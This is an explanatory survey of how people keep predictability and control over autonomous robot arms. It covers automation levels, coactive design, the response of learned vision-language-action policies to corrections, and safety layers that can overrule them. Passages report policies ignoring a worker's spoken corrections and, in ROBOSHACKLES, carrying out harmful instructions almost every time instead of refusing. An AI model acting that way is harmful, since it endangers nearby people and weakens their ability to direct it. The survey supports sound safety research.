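| 3 | Narrows the list to a few trays |
| 4 | Suggests one tray |
| 5 | Has the arm lift the suggested tray if the worker approves |
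| 6 | Gives her a limited time to veto the lift, then goes ahead |
| 7 | Has the arm lift the tray, then always informs her |
| 8 | Has the arm lift the tray and informs her if she asks |
| 9 | Has the arm lift the tray and informs her if the program judges it necessary |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores her |

For safety, the biggest change comes between levels 5 and 6. If the worker is looking the other way, the arm stays still at level 5 but moves at level 6. The length of the veto period also matters, because the worker needs about three quarters of a second to react and reach a button. With a veto period of half a second, a level 6 arm would in practice operate at level 7.

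Levels 7 to 10 of the autonomy scale differ mainly in what the software reports to the operator. The scale therefore covers directability at the lower end and observability at the upper end, but it doesn't measure predictability. A level 10 arm that always clears the trays from left to right would be easier to predict than a level 7 arm that changes its order every day.

Sheridan and Verplank designed the scale for a single decision, but other researchers applied it to whole jobs and machines. Sheridan later said that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

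### Why an autonomous arm is harder to predict

Klein, Woods and colleagues, in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, argued in 2004 that autonomy and adaptation make people less confident that they can predict a machine. This can happen even if a more capable machine makes fewer mistakes. A worker who tells a robot arm to lift the third tray knows where it is going without looking up, but she wouldn't know this if the arm chose the tray itself.

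Suppose the arm has to move eight trays, and each tray takes five movements: go to it, grip it, lift it, carry it and set it down. If the worker orders each movement separately, she knows what comes next and could choose something else at 40 points. If she orders one tray at a time, she has eight such points. If she just says "clear the table", she has one, and the arm could then take the trays in any of 40,320 orders.

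The same design change makes the arm harder to predict and harder to direct, but the two losses need separate remedies. If the arm worked in a fixed order from left to right, the person working with it would regain most of her ability to predict it, but none of her lost opportunities to intervene. To restore those, the engineer has to add a way to interrupt or correct the arm while it works.

Adaptation adds to the difficulty. Pandya and colleagues' simulated robot and its human partner kept switching goals in response to each other. The same could happen more slowly at the canteen table if the arm's software learned the worker's habits while she learned the arm's.

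The worker's attention may also drift. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more autonomous and reliable a system becomes, the less its operators know about the situation and the less likely they are to be able to take over. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research on people working with automation, describes a related "lumberjack effect." More automation helps while everything goes well, but people come to depend on it and may do worse when it fails.

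The worker at the canteen table is therefore likely to be looking at the glasses instead of the arm on the rare occasions when the arm moves in the wrong direction.

### An experiment with an error-free partner

The 2012 paper tested the effects of autonomy when the machine makes no mistakes. In a computer game called Blocks World for Teams, a person and a software agent each controlled a figure that fetched coloured blocks from nine rooms and delivered them in a set order. The players could not see each other, and each saw only the blocks in the room they were in.

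Johnson and colleagues programmed the agent to carry out every task efficiently and remember everything it had seen. They recruited 24 students at Delft University of Technology, who played once under each of four conditions:

| Condition | What the person ordered | What the agent decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single actions, such as entering a room or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Combined actions, such as going to a room and entering it | How to carry out the combined action |
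| 3 | Finding or delivering a particular colour | Where to search |
| 4 | Achieving the goal | Everything, including what to fetch next |

Afterwards, the students ranked the conditions by how demanding the agent was and how well they could follow and anticipate its actions. The researchers analysed the rankings with the Friedman test, which checks whether average ranks differ by more than chance would explain:

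$$\chi^2=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\bar R_j-\frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of people (24), $k$ the number of conditions (4) and $\bar R_j$ the average rank of condition $j$. If people ranked at random, every average would be near 2.5 and the result would be small. A result above 7.815 is statistically significant. If all 24 people gave the same ranking, the result would be 72, so dividing the result by 72 measures their agreement on a scale from 0 to 1.

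| What people ranked | Friedman result | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| How demanding the agent was | 34.2 | 0.48 |
| How aware they were of its present and future actions | 49.7 | 0.69 |
| Which agent they would like to play with again | 22.2 | 0.31 |

As the agent's autonomy increased, it demanded less of people but became harder to follow. People agreed more closely about the loss of awareness than about the reduction in work. Ranks show only the order, so the size of the differences is unknown.

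The effect on speed was much less clear. Average completion times first improved and then worsened as autonomy increased. The researchers had predicted this pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Times varied by about 160 seconds between games, while a typical coordination error added only about 30 seconds.

Johnson and colleagues also point out that the most autonomous condition was not the fastest for 83 percent of the participants. This is weak evidence, because even if all four conditions were equally fast, any one of them would fail to come first for about 75 percent of people. With 24 participants, chance alone would then produce a result of 83 percent or more about one time in four.

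Both players sometimes carried a block of the same colour, which wasted one player's trip. This happened almost only in condition 4, where the agent chose the colour itself. The agent also blocked the person's way into a room far more often in that condition. Players lost ten blocks in all, five in condition 4 and three in condition 1, which is too few to show a pattern.

The agent spent much less time idle in the more autonomous conditions, but the teams did not clearly finish sooner. A manager who judged the canteen arm by how busy it was could wrongly conclude that it was speeding up the work. Most participants preferred condition 3, and 63 percent thought it produced the best team, compared with 17 percent for condition 4. One reason they gave was that the agent was automatic but they still had control.

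The experiment shows that a machine can be opaque without making errors. But it can't show that autonomy always makes a machine opaque, because the researchers withheld almost all support for coordination. The agent reported when it had finished a task, but never what it had seen or what it planned to do.

The experiment also changed the available commands as it increased the agent's autonomy. From condition 2 onwards, new commands replaced the old ones, so a person in condition 4 could no longer tell the agent to fetch the red block. Some of the trouble in condition 4 may therefore have come from the missing commands rather than from the agent's ability to choose.

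A canteen worker could at least see the robot arm, whereas the students could not see the agent. But a blocked doorway in the game delayed the students by only a few seconds, while an arm that moved into the worker's path could break a bone.

### Coactive design

Johnson and colleagues then developed coactive design, a method that treats the dependence between person and robot as part of the design from the start. The dependence is hard if the job can't go ahead without help, and soft if help would make the work faster or more reliable. An arm that can't lift a full rack has a hard dependence on the worker. If the arm can usually recognise a tray but does better when she points, that dependence is soft.

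The main tool is an interdependence analysis table. The designer breaks the job into small steps and lists the knowledge, skills and resources that each one requires. For each step, the designer then colours a cell to show how well one party could perform it:

- **Green** means that the performer can do the step alone.
- **Yellow** means that the performer can do it, but not with complete reliability.
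- **Orange** means that the performer can contribute but needs help.
- **Red** means that the performer can't do it.

The colour of a neighbouring cell shows how the other party could help. Red means no help is possible, orange means help is necessary, yellow means help would improve reliability and green means it would improve efficiency. The designer repeats this with the roles reversed. Wherever help is possible, the designer works out what each party would need to see, predict and control to give or receive it.

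Johnson and colleagues used the method in the 2013 DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge. Remote operators controlled a simulated humanoid called Atlas, with a delay of at least half a second on the connection. In one task the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. Part of the analysis for picking up the hose can be put in a few lines:

| Step | Robot | Operator | What the team provided |
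|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | Could not do it | Could do it easily from video | A model of the hose that the operator dragged into place on the screen |
| Carry out footsteps | Had to do it | Could add little because of the delay | Walking software, on which the team spent a lot of effort |
| Position the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | A virtual arm that turned green for possible positions and red for impossible ones |
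| Check the grasp | Could not do it | Could do it with a good view | A three-dimensional view that the operator could turn |

The table saved the team from programming the robot to recognise the hose, a task the operator was better at. The team also kept more than one way of positioning the hand. The operator used the virtual arm for 99 percent of arm commands, but Johnson and colleagues report that they would have failed three of the five hose runs without the option of moving individual joints.

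### From a closed script to one the operator could change

The team also tried to automate the grasp by recording the actions of a successful attempt as a script and having the robot repeat them. The script often failed. Once it started, the operator could not check whether the hand was holding the hose, and neither could the robot.

In the next version, the operator could play the script one step at a time, see a preview of the next action on the screen, and check the grasp. But if the hand was slightly out of place, the operator could only abandon the attempt and record a new script. In the final version, the operator could change, repeat or skip a step.

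The same kind of script moved the robot's arm in all three versions. The team first changed how much the operator could see, then how much they could alter. This example is more useful than Blocks World for judging whether autonomy and directability conflict, because the team added control without removing the automation.

The operator used an average of ten scripts in each of the five hose runs, and half of the scripts ran without intervention. In a typical run, the operator paused the scripts nine times to check them and made seven corrections. Eight of the 50 scripts still failed, but the operator recovered from every failure.

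These recoveries mattered because a run used many scripts. If each script has a 16 percent chance of failing and the failures are independent, a run of ten scripts has no failures only about 17 percent of the time (0.84¹⁰). An operator who can repair a failed step can complete the run even when some scripts fail.

The team won the challenge with 52 of a possible 60 points, and the runner-up scored 39. This is encouraging but weak evidence that coactive design caused the win. The teams also differed in their programmers, operators, walking software and practice, and no one entered the same robot both with and without the method. The scores also don't measure how much control the runner-up's operators had. Johnson and colleagues were describing their own team's success.

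The comparison between the three scripts is closer to a test because the team and the task stayed the same, but it was informal. Johnson and colleagues give no failure rates for the first two scripts, and the team was presumably also getting better at the task.

The operator also had an advantage over the canteen worker, because the simulated robot could pause for as long as the operator needed, within a limit of 30 minutes per attempt, and nobody's hand was in the way. When an arm pauses beside the canteen worker, it delays the worker's task as well as its own.

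### The dispute over levels of automation

Researchers disagree about whether designers should still think in levels. In 2011, Johnson and colleagues, who developed coactive design, objected that the scale ranks different functions (listing options, choosing one, acting on it and reporting the result) in a single order. A higher level doesn't always give the machine more influence. If the arm's software lists only two trays at level 3, and the worker can't see the others, the software has already made most of the decision.

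The same machine can look fully autonomous or not autonomous at all, depending on whether autonomy means self-sufficiency or self-directedness, and a single number can't show both. For example, an arm that can choose and lift trays unaided, but acts only when the worker asks and approves, is entirely self-sufficient but has no self-directedness.

Johnson and colleagues noticed another safety gap in Sheridan and Verplank's level 6. In the description, the computer informs the person in time to stop it, but the accompanying list of functions does not include a stop. A designer who followed the list could build a level 6 arm that the worker has no way to stop.

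The defenders of levels of automation began with a practical concern, which was keeping operators involved. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) explored intermediate levels, where the person and the machine share the task. Many later studies have measured how the choice of level affects people's performance, workload and situation awareness.

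The National Academies side with Endsley and David Kaber and regard the critics' claims as refuted. In their summary of the defence, levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, help designers work out the effects on people, can change during a task, and describe decisions that somebody has to make anyway. The last point is hard to dispute, because an engineer who rejects the scale still has to decide whether the arm waits for approval.

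The claim about prediction has been challenged but not refuted. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning re-examined the 18 studies in a meta-analysis that supported the lumberjack effect. Only four included any participants who were not students. Those four gave little support for consistent effects of automation on performance, workload or awareness.

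Jamieson and Skraaning also report their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator. The operators' awareness of the situation rose with the level of automation, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning had not yet published the full results, so this finding deserves some caution. They also cite several airlines that defined strict levels of automation for their pilots but abandoned them after trying them in service, because pilots combine cockpit functions in ways that don't fit a single scale.

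They do accept that levels may predict behaviour in simple work that students can learn in a few hours. Clearing a canteen table is arguably closer to such work than to running a nuclear plant, so the lumberjack effect may apply to the worker even if it doesn't apply to expert operators.

The two sides have moved somewhat closer on design. Endsley argued in 2018 that levels are useful but that designers also need a broader model. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), Kaber recommended levels for a system's first concept and coactive design for detailed design and testing. This division is sensible because a level can help an engineer decide roughly how much to automate, but an inspector who knows only that the arm is "level 7" cannot tell whether the worker can stop it in time.

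### Changing the level during the work

Adjustable autonomy lets the division of work change during a task. In adaptable automation, the person makes the change and therefore knows it has happened. In adaptive automation, the system makes the change. The National Academies cite a 2021 review by Calhoun, which found that adaptable automation generally led to better performance, lower workload and more satisfied users than adaptive automation, although there were few studies.

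When people set a robot's level of autonomy themselves, they may be too busy to change it when they most need to. An adaptive system can step in at once. The US Air Force has a system that takes control of a fighter aircraft when it is about to hit the ground. The National Academies report that this system has saved several lives, but warn that it may make pilots complacent.

An adaptive arm could be dangerous at the canteen table if the software changed what the worker's silence means. Suppose the arm normally waits for her approval, but the software switches to level 6 when she seems busy leaning over the trays. Her silence, which had kept the arm still, now allows it to move. If the system can change levels, it should be free to become more cautious by itself, but only the worker should be able to make it less cautious.

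Another approach is to let people call up prepared routines, known as plays. The worker might choose "clear the left half", and the arm would handle the details within limits she already knows. The National Academies cite experiments with military tasks in which plays reduced workload, even in situations the plays weren't designed for. They also caution that researchers need to learn more about how plays affect people's awareness.

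### Whether autonomy has to reduce control

Autonomy and directability conflict partly because of how autonomy is defined. If autonomy includes freedom from outside control, then a more autonomous robot is by definition less directable, and level 10 is the extreme case. But a designer can build an arm that chooses its own trays without waiting for orders and still has to follow the worker's orders when she gives them.

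The hose scripts support this distinction, because half of them ran unattended although the operator could have changed any step. Blocks World is also consistent with it, because people there liked an agent that handled the search for them, as long as they still chose the colour. Neither result proves that good support removes every drawback of autonomy.

A cleaner test varies the two separately. Engineers could build four versions of the canteen arm, in which either the worker or the software chooses the tray, and the arm either does or doesn't light up the next tray and wait for a possible veto. Researchers would then count how often people wrongly predict its next move. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

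| Wrong predictions per hour | Worker chooses | Software chooses | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without light and veto | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| With light and veto, if support solves the problem | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| With light and veto, if autonomy itself is the problem | 1 | 9 | 8 |

The important figure is the difference between the increases. If the increase falls from 8 to 1, missing support caused most of the trouble, but if it stays at 8, the cause was autonomy itself. The Blocks World study measured only the equivalent of the top row.

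Signals that show what a robot will do next probably solve only part of the problem. A light on the tray that a robot arm will reach for next can show a worker where the arm is going, but only if she is looking. The National Academies similarly say that transparency helps only after a person has turned their attention to the machine. They also conclude that intermediate levels of autonomy improve people's awareness but don't fully solve the problem of operators losing track of what the machine is doing.

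Directability seems easier to preserve than predictability. Engineers can keep a stop button, a veto and a way to correct each step however capable the software becomes, but getting a worker to keep watching a robot arm that rarely needs intervention is much harder.

Even a veto takes time. If the arm waits one second before each of eight lifts, clearing the table takes eight seconds longer. A canteen manager might well want to shorten the wait, especially if nobody has used the veto for several months. If the manager cuts it to a tenth of a second, the worker will still see the light come on, but she won't have time to object.

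## Robots controlled by learned models

So far, an engineer has written the canteen arm's rules, such as clearing the trays from left to right. Many newer robots instead run a learned policy, which is a controller trained on data to turn sensor readings, and often a spoken or written instruction, into actions. Developers record robots doing many different jobs and train a neural network to produce similar movements, without anyone writing a rule about trays.

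A worker can then tell the arm to leave the tray by the window without calling an engineer. But she has less information for predicting how the arm will move, and she can't be sure it will do what she said.

### From camera images to movements

Most of these policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one from the American company Physical Intelligence. It has about 5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and works roughly like this:

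1. Up to four cameras and the sensors in the joints report the present state of the scene and the robot.
2. A large network, which began as a model for describing pictures in words, combines this with the instruction.
3. A smaller network, the "action expert", produces a block of 50 future positions for the joints.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of them, and the model starts on the next block.

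In action chunking, the model outputs a block of future steps at once. For an arm with six joints and a gripper, a block of 50 steps consists of 350 numbers. Chunking makes movement smooth and avoids running the large network at every step, which would be too slow. However, *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (2026) points out that the whole block is based on one observation. If the worker puts her hand on a tray just after the cameras take their pictures, the rest of the block doesn't account for it.

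Some systems, such as Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, pair a VLA with a reasoning model that talks to people, plans the steps and checks progress (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports that developers still widely build on π0.5, which Physical Intelligence released in 2025.

### Why the movements are hard to foresee

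Chance enters at the third step. π0.7 uses flow matching, in which the action expert starts from random numbers and shifts them in several stages until they form a sensible movement. With five equal stages, the number that π0.7 uses, each stage is

$$A_{k+1}=A_k+\tfrac{1}{5}\,v(A_k,\,k/5,\,o,\,\ell),\qquad k=0,\dots,4$$

Here $A_0$ is the random starting block, $A_5$ is the finished one, $o$ is the observation, $\ell$ is the instruction, and $v$ is the direction the network has learned to output.

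Suppose half of the people who demonstrated the job took the left tray first and half took the right one. A network that averaged the demonstrations would send the gripper into the gap between the trays. Flow matching avoids this because its random start tips the movement towards one tray or the other. But the worker could then see the arm go left one day and right the next, even though the trays are in the same places.

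An engineer can remove the randomness by using the same random start every time. As *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) explains, the random start fully determines the block once the inputs and settings are fixed, so reusing it makes the program deterministic. This helps engineers reproduce a fault, but it doesn't help the worker much, because the camera images are never quite the same twice.

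The designer also cannot list the possible movements in advance, because the model has too many possible inputs. Each colour image that π0.7 processes contains about 600,000 numbers, and the model may take in six images from each camera. Engineers can test a few thousand situations and hope that the others resemble them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* advertises that its models "figure out new situations on the fly", and such a robot is valuable because it can make movements that nobody planned.

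Even some apparent settings are only requests to the model. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 partly on failed and clumsy attempts, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. When the robot works, the prompt specifies the highest quality, no mistakes and a fairly fast performance. An employer could request a slower performance, but the prompt would not limit the arm's speed, so a real limit has to come from elsewhere in the control system.

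### Ordinary changes in wording and scene

Researchers have tested learned policies under the kinds of changes that happen every day in a workplace. Most of this work uses simulation, often LIBERO, a popular set of table-top tasks.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varied the objects' layout, the camera position, the robot's starting posture, the wording of the instructions, the lighting, the background and the image noise. The models' success rate fell from 95 percent to below 30 percent under modest changes. Changing the wording did little harm because the models tended to ignore the instructions altogether.

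Other studies found that wording had large effects. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) tested whether models adjust to heavier objects, using 20 attempts per task and condition. When the object's name was reworded and the object was made heavier, success fell from 71 to 12 percent for SmolVLA and from 81 to 49 percent for OpenVLA. The extra weight accounted for at most 8 points of each drop, and the new name accounted for the rest. Another model, π0.5, stayed within 5 points of its normal score.

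But π0.5 did badly in *Colosseum V2* (2026), which uses other tasks. With two arms, it kept about 36 percent of its usual success rate when researchers paraphrased the instruction and 28 percent when they gave no instruction. ACT, a smaller and older policy, lost less than 1 percent, and the researchers suspect that it ignores language. In a comparison on five tasks, real robots showed the same overall trends as the simulation but different success rates.

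If a robot's score stays steady when its instructions are reworded, the robot may understand many phrasings or none. These cases are hard to tell apart when the scene suggests only one job, because the robot can do that job without understanding the instruction. The difference shows when a worker says "not that one", because the robot has to understand the words to respond correctly.

In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the models' success rates on paraphrased instructions ranged from 51 to 82 percent, and the models that coped best with new wording were not the ones that coped best with visual changes. A supplier's tests of an arm under different lighting therefore give a buyer little information about how it will respond to workers who word instructions differently.

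*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that replacing a single internal feature of a model raised its success on paraphrased instructions from 60 to 96 percent. The paper concludes that the language part of the model had identified the task correctly and the action part had mishandled it. If this is common, a robot could correctly repeat which tray a worker meant and still reach for another.

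### Changes while the robot is moving

Most tests that change a robot's conditions do so before the robot starts. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) compared such changes with ones made while the robot is moving. The simulated robots had to carry out five instructions in a row, and something changed during one of them, such as the lighting, the camera position or the position of a block.

Ten policies completed an average of 70 percent of the affected instructions when nothing changed, 61 percent when the change was present from the start of the instruction, and 63 percent when it happened mid-motion. These averages understate the effect because in many runs the planned change never happened, and those runs kept their original results.

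Two findings matter more to a person standing nearby. First, when the block that the robot was about to stack another block on moved, the robot completed a different task in 41 of 395 runs. Second, even when a policy completed the affected instruction, it was 5 to 17 percentage points less likely to complete the next one than if nothing had changed. A worker who moves a lamp and then sees the arm lift one tray without trouble might therefore relax too early.

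These studies recorded only whether the robot completed its task, so they did not measure danger. The worker's safety depends on where the arm goes when it fails. An arm that misses a tray might stop above it, which is only a nuisance, or sweep across the table, where it could hit her.

### How long a correction has to wait

Spoken instructions let people redirect a robot without training. Ai and colleagues talked π0.7 through tasks that were missing from its training data, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one step at a time. They could then use the recorded coaching to train a planner that gave the same instructions by itself. (A robot that retrained itself like this at work would come under legal rules on self-evolving behaviour.)

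A new instruction affects the movement only when the model produces its next block. If the robot carries out $n$ steps of each block at $f$ steps per second, and the model needs a time $T_c$ to compute the next one, the longest wait is

$$T=\frac{n}{f}+T_c$$

The table gives the first part of this wait, with the distance an arm covers meanwhile at 0.5 metres per second.

| Robot and block | Longest wait for the next block | Distance at 0.5 m/s |
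|---|---|---|
| π0.7, 15 steps at 50 per second | 0.30 s | 15 cm |
| π0.7, 25 steps at 50 per second | 0.50 s | 25 cm |
| π0.7 on the heavier UR5e arms, 25 steps at 20 per second | 1.25 s | 63 cm |
| Any robot that carries out all 50 steps at 50 per second | 1.00 s | 50 cm |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device on a Unitree G1 humanoid | 1.60 s | 80 cm |

The last row comes from *CLIFT* (2026), in which the model plans again only after the robot has finished the whole block.

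Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 to tolerate a computing time of up to 0.24 seconds. Running 25 steps at 50 per second takes another half second, so the longest wait is 0.74 seconds. The worker also needs a quarter of a second to react and perhaps a second to say "not that one", so the arm may not change course until two seconds after she noticed the mistake. By then it has moved a metre. The stop button on the edge of the worktable would have brought it to rest in little more than one second. Unlike a spoken "stop" that goes through the model, which is handled like any other instruction, the button doesn't depend on the model recognising her words.

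Shorter blocks reduce the wait but can make the robot's motion jerky, because successive blocks may not fit together. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026), the robot had to carry out a minimum number of steps before it could switch to a newer block. The paper acknowledges that this slows the robot's response.

*Leave No Observation Behind* (Sendai, Alvarez and Matsushima, 2025) adds a small network that uses the latest observation to adjust the planned movement at every step. Compared with an existing method for joining blocks of movement smoothly, this raised the success rate by 23 percentage points on 12 fast-moving simulated tasks and by 7 points on a set of LIBERO tasks. These adjustments should help an arm follow a tray that someone has nudged. But the small network doesn't take in new instructions, so the worker's words would presumably have no effect until the large network next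 runs.

### Corrections in the middle of a task

Even when an instruction arrives in time, the robot may not be able to act on it. Pakdamansavoji replaced the instruction partway through a movement in 230 simulated runs. Policies completed the new task about 9 percentage points less often than when they had received it from the start. Only 4 of the 38 failed runs finished the original task, so a worker could not have assumed that a robot that failed to carry out her new instruction would finish the old task instead.

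In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect. They started two learned policies on a LIBERO task and changed the task after three blocks. The first policy then completed the new task in 7 percent of attempts and the second in 20 percent. When only the object changed ("the milk, not the butter"), the first succeeded in 71 percent of attempts and the second in 47 percent.

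The difference probably comes from training. The policies in Pakdamansavoji's tests are built for sequences of tasks, so they often start a task with the arm wherever the previous one left it. According to Zhang and colleagues, their policies can follow an instruction only when the arm is in a familiar position, and an arm halfway through the wrong task is not. An employer would therefore want to know whether the developer trained the canteen arm to switch tasks partway through.

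Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to have the robot open its gripper and retrace its movements backwards until it reaches a familiar position, then start on the new instruction. This raised the two policies' success rates to 91 and 100 percent on changed tasks, and to 100 percent for both on changed objects.

The method works well in simulation but would need changes at the canteen table. If the arm opens its gripper halfway through a lift, it drops the tray. The arm also returns to the space it has just left, where the worker may have put her hand.

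Corrections about how to move are even harder for a policy to follow. In each attempt, Zhang and colleagues added a fixed, unknown error to every motion command, which might make the hand drift to the left. They also added advice such as "push right, slightly" to the instruction. Success fell from 42 to 16 percent. The policy responded to the extra words but not to their meaning, and moved the same way when the researchers reversed the advice. After they trained it to use such advice, it succeeded in 84 percent of attempts.

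Some systems use a planner to handle interruptions. In *Hi Robot* (2025), a person can interrupt at any point by speaking or typing, for example to say "that's not trash". The planner immediately plans a new step, and the robot can confirm it or ask for clarification. *VITA-E* (2025) argues that Hi Robot and similar systems still finish their current small step before the new plan takes effect. These accounts are compatible, since a planner can respond at once while the arm completes a movement already under way. This could be worse for the worker than no reply, because the robot might say "OK, I'll leave it" while its gripper is still closing on the tray.

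Training can also lead a model to ignore instructions. Ai and colleagues warn that this often happens in scenes where the robot always did the same thing during training. They tested this with a job similar to the canteen worker's. In the training data, robots clearing tables put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and the researchers asked for the reverse. π0.7 followed this instruction much better than its predecessors. That is encouraging, but a worker is most likely to correct a robot when it is doing what it usually does, which is also when the model may ignore the correction.

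### Robots that ask for help

A robot could avoid some wrong movements by asking a person first, but it is hard to decide when it should ask. It will guess if it never asks, and it won't be any help if it asks about every tray.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction, which Thumm and colleagues used for the worker's wrist, to a choice between options. In the simplest form, the engineer notes the probability the model gave to the right option in each example. If the engineer has 99 examples and accepts one miss in ten, the threshold is the 90th highest of these probabilities, say 0.2. The robot then considers every option to which the model gives at least 0.2, and this set will contain the right one at least 90 percent of the time.

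If the worker says "take the tray by the window" and the model gives the left tray a score of 0.55, the middle one 0.35 and the right one 0.10, two trays pass the threshold, so the arm asks which one she means. If the left tray gets 0.90, only that tray passes, and the arm takes it without asking.

As with the wrist, the guarantee holds only for cases like the examples, so it could fail when a new colleague phrases a request unusually. It also covers only the interpretation of the worker's request, not the robot's movement, so the robot can identify the tray she wants with high confidence and still hit her arm while reaching for it.

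Other methods monitor the movements themselves. π0-FAST, a version of π0 that produces movements piece by piece as a language model produces words, can call for a person when its probabilities are spread over many options. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) criticises the usual practice of averaging this uncertainty over a whole movement, because the average can hide a brief rise. If a movement has 50 steps, and the uncertainty is 2.0 for three consecutive steps as the gripper closes and 0.1 for the rest, the average is only 0.21, which looks harmless. The highest average over any three consecutive steps is 2.0, which would raise the alarm.

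A small uncertainty can also grow as the robot moves, so *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold for asking by whether the robot completes whole tasks, not by whether individual movements are right.

Unnecessary help can make a robot slower and less reliable. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a second model watched the robot and advised it. When nothing was wrong, the robot's policy succeeded in 96 percent of attempts without advice and 89 percent with it, a drop the researchers attributed to occasional false alarms. The robot also held still for about 8 seconds during each consultation. A person would often answer faster, but would have to interrupt their own work to do so.

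### A simple layer that can overrule the model

The upper limit for performance level d is one dangerous failure per million hours. To show by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that a learned model meets this limit, engineers would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. A hundred robots running day and night would take almost three and a half years to complete the test, and engineers would have to repeat it every time they retrained the model.

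The usual remedy is to leave the learned model unchanged and put a much simpler program between it and the motors. This program checks each command and changes the dangerous ones. It is short enough for engineers to analyse completely, so they can prove that it works as long as the sensors and brakes do. Thumm and colleagues' program, for example, lets an arm move only if it could still stop before reaching a person.

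Many such layers for VLAs use a control barrier function. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes these as fast to compute and as interfering little with the robot's normal work. The engineer defines a safety margin $h$, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The layer then accepts a command $u$ in a situation $x$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u)\ge-\gamma\,h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\gamma$ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. In words, the margin may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it, so it never drops below zero. If a command breaks this rule, the layer replaces it with the closest one that doesn't.

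Suppose the canteen arm must not cross a line on the table. It is moving towards the line at a speed $v$, the line is a distance $d$ away, and the arm can brake at up to $a$. It needs $v^2/2a$ to stop, so the margin is the distance left over:

$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Putting this into the condition gives the highest acceleration the layer will allow:

$$u\le a\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v}-1\right)$$

The arm moves at 1.0 metre per second and stops in 0.3 seconds, so it brakes at 3.3 metres per second squared and needs 15 centimetres. With $\gamma$ set to 2 per second, the limits are:

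| Distance to the line | Margin | Highest acceleration | What the arm may do at this speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 m | 0.75 m | +1.7 m/s² | Speed up moderately |
| 0.65 m | 0.50 m | 0 | Keep its speed |
| 0.40 m | 0.25 m | −1.7 m/s² | Only brake, at half strength or more |
| 0.15 m | 0 | −3.3 m/s² | Only brake as hard as it can |

If the learned model commands an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the layer leaves the command unchanged at 0.90 metres and overrides it at the other three distances. A larger $\gamma$ lets the arm keep its speed for longer and then brake harder.

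The example leaves out the 0.1 seconds the arm takes to react. To allow for this, the engineer would have to move the line 10 centimetres further out. The example also assumes a fixed line, but near people the margin has to include their movement too, as the protective separation distance does.

The layer has to check every step. If it checked only the start of each block, a hand that appeared a moment later would go unprotected for up to 1.6 seconds on the Unitree humanoid.

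A layer like this is also the best place to apply some spoken corrections. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, cites work in which a person's words update the limits that a safety controller enforces. If somebody spills soup on a table, for example, a worker could say "stay away from the middle", and the system would add a limit around that area. The language model might put the limit in the wrong place, but if the limit is correct, the controller will keep the arm out of the area even when the learned policy doesn't follow the worker's instruction.

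### What the layer misses

The layer in the example monitors distance and speed, so it can't detect whether the arm is doing the right job. The arm breaks no rule if it picks up a bread knife instead of a tray and carries it slowly past the worker, just outside the minimum distance. It also breaks no rule if it gently stacks a full tray where the tray will later slide off.

Engineers can add rules for dangers such as knives, but only for those they think of, and the rules work only if the cameras recognise the object. Recognising objects usually takes another learned model, which brings back the problem the layer was meant to solve. Gemini Robotics ER 2, the reasoning model that accompanies Gemini Robotics 2, can reportedly detect people and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. Parada calls it Google's safest robotics model to date but gives no failure rate. It may be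 a useful extra precaution, but removing the laser scanner because of it would be a mistake.

Overruling the model can also make it perform worse, because the layer leaves the arm in a position the model did not plan for, much as a push would. In Pakdamansavoji's simulations, a single push on the arm lowered success by only about 4 points, but a layer that intervenes repeatedly beside a busy worker may have a larger effect.

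### Judging whether an instruction is safe

A distance rule can't detect a harmful request, so developers also want the model to judge what it should do. Several benchmarks test this judgment, and they measure quite different abilities.

Google's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether a model can judge if an action would be safe, based on a written description or a picture. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) scores the answers by how often they agree with people's judgements. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), researchers gave models written rules of behaviour and revised the rules automatically, which raised agreement for one set of rules from 68.7 to 80.6 percent. The later version in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) draws on records of real injuries, adds videos, and includes questions such as how severe the most likely injury would be.

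Results are much worse in tests where the model has to act. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) gave 13 policies harmful instructions involving hands, people, fire, electricity, water and falls. The safe response was to refuse or stay still. Ten policies produced a movement every time, another did so in 99.92 percent of cases, and OpenVLA, which performed best, still moved in 95.67 percent.

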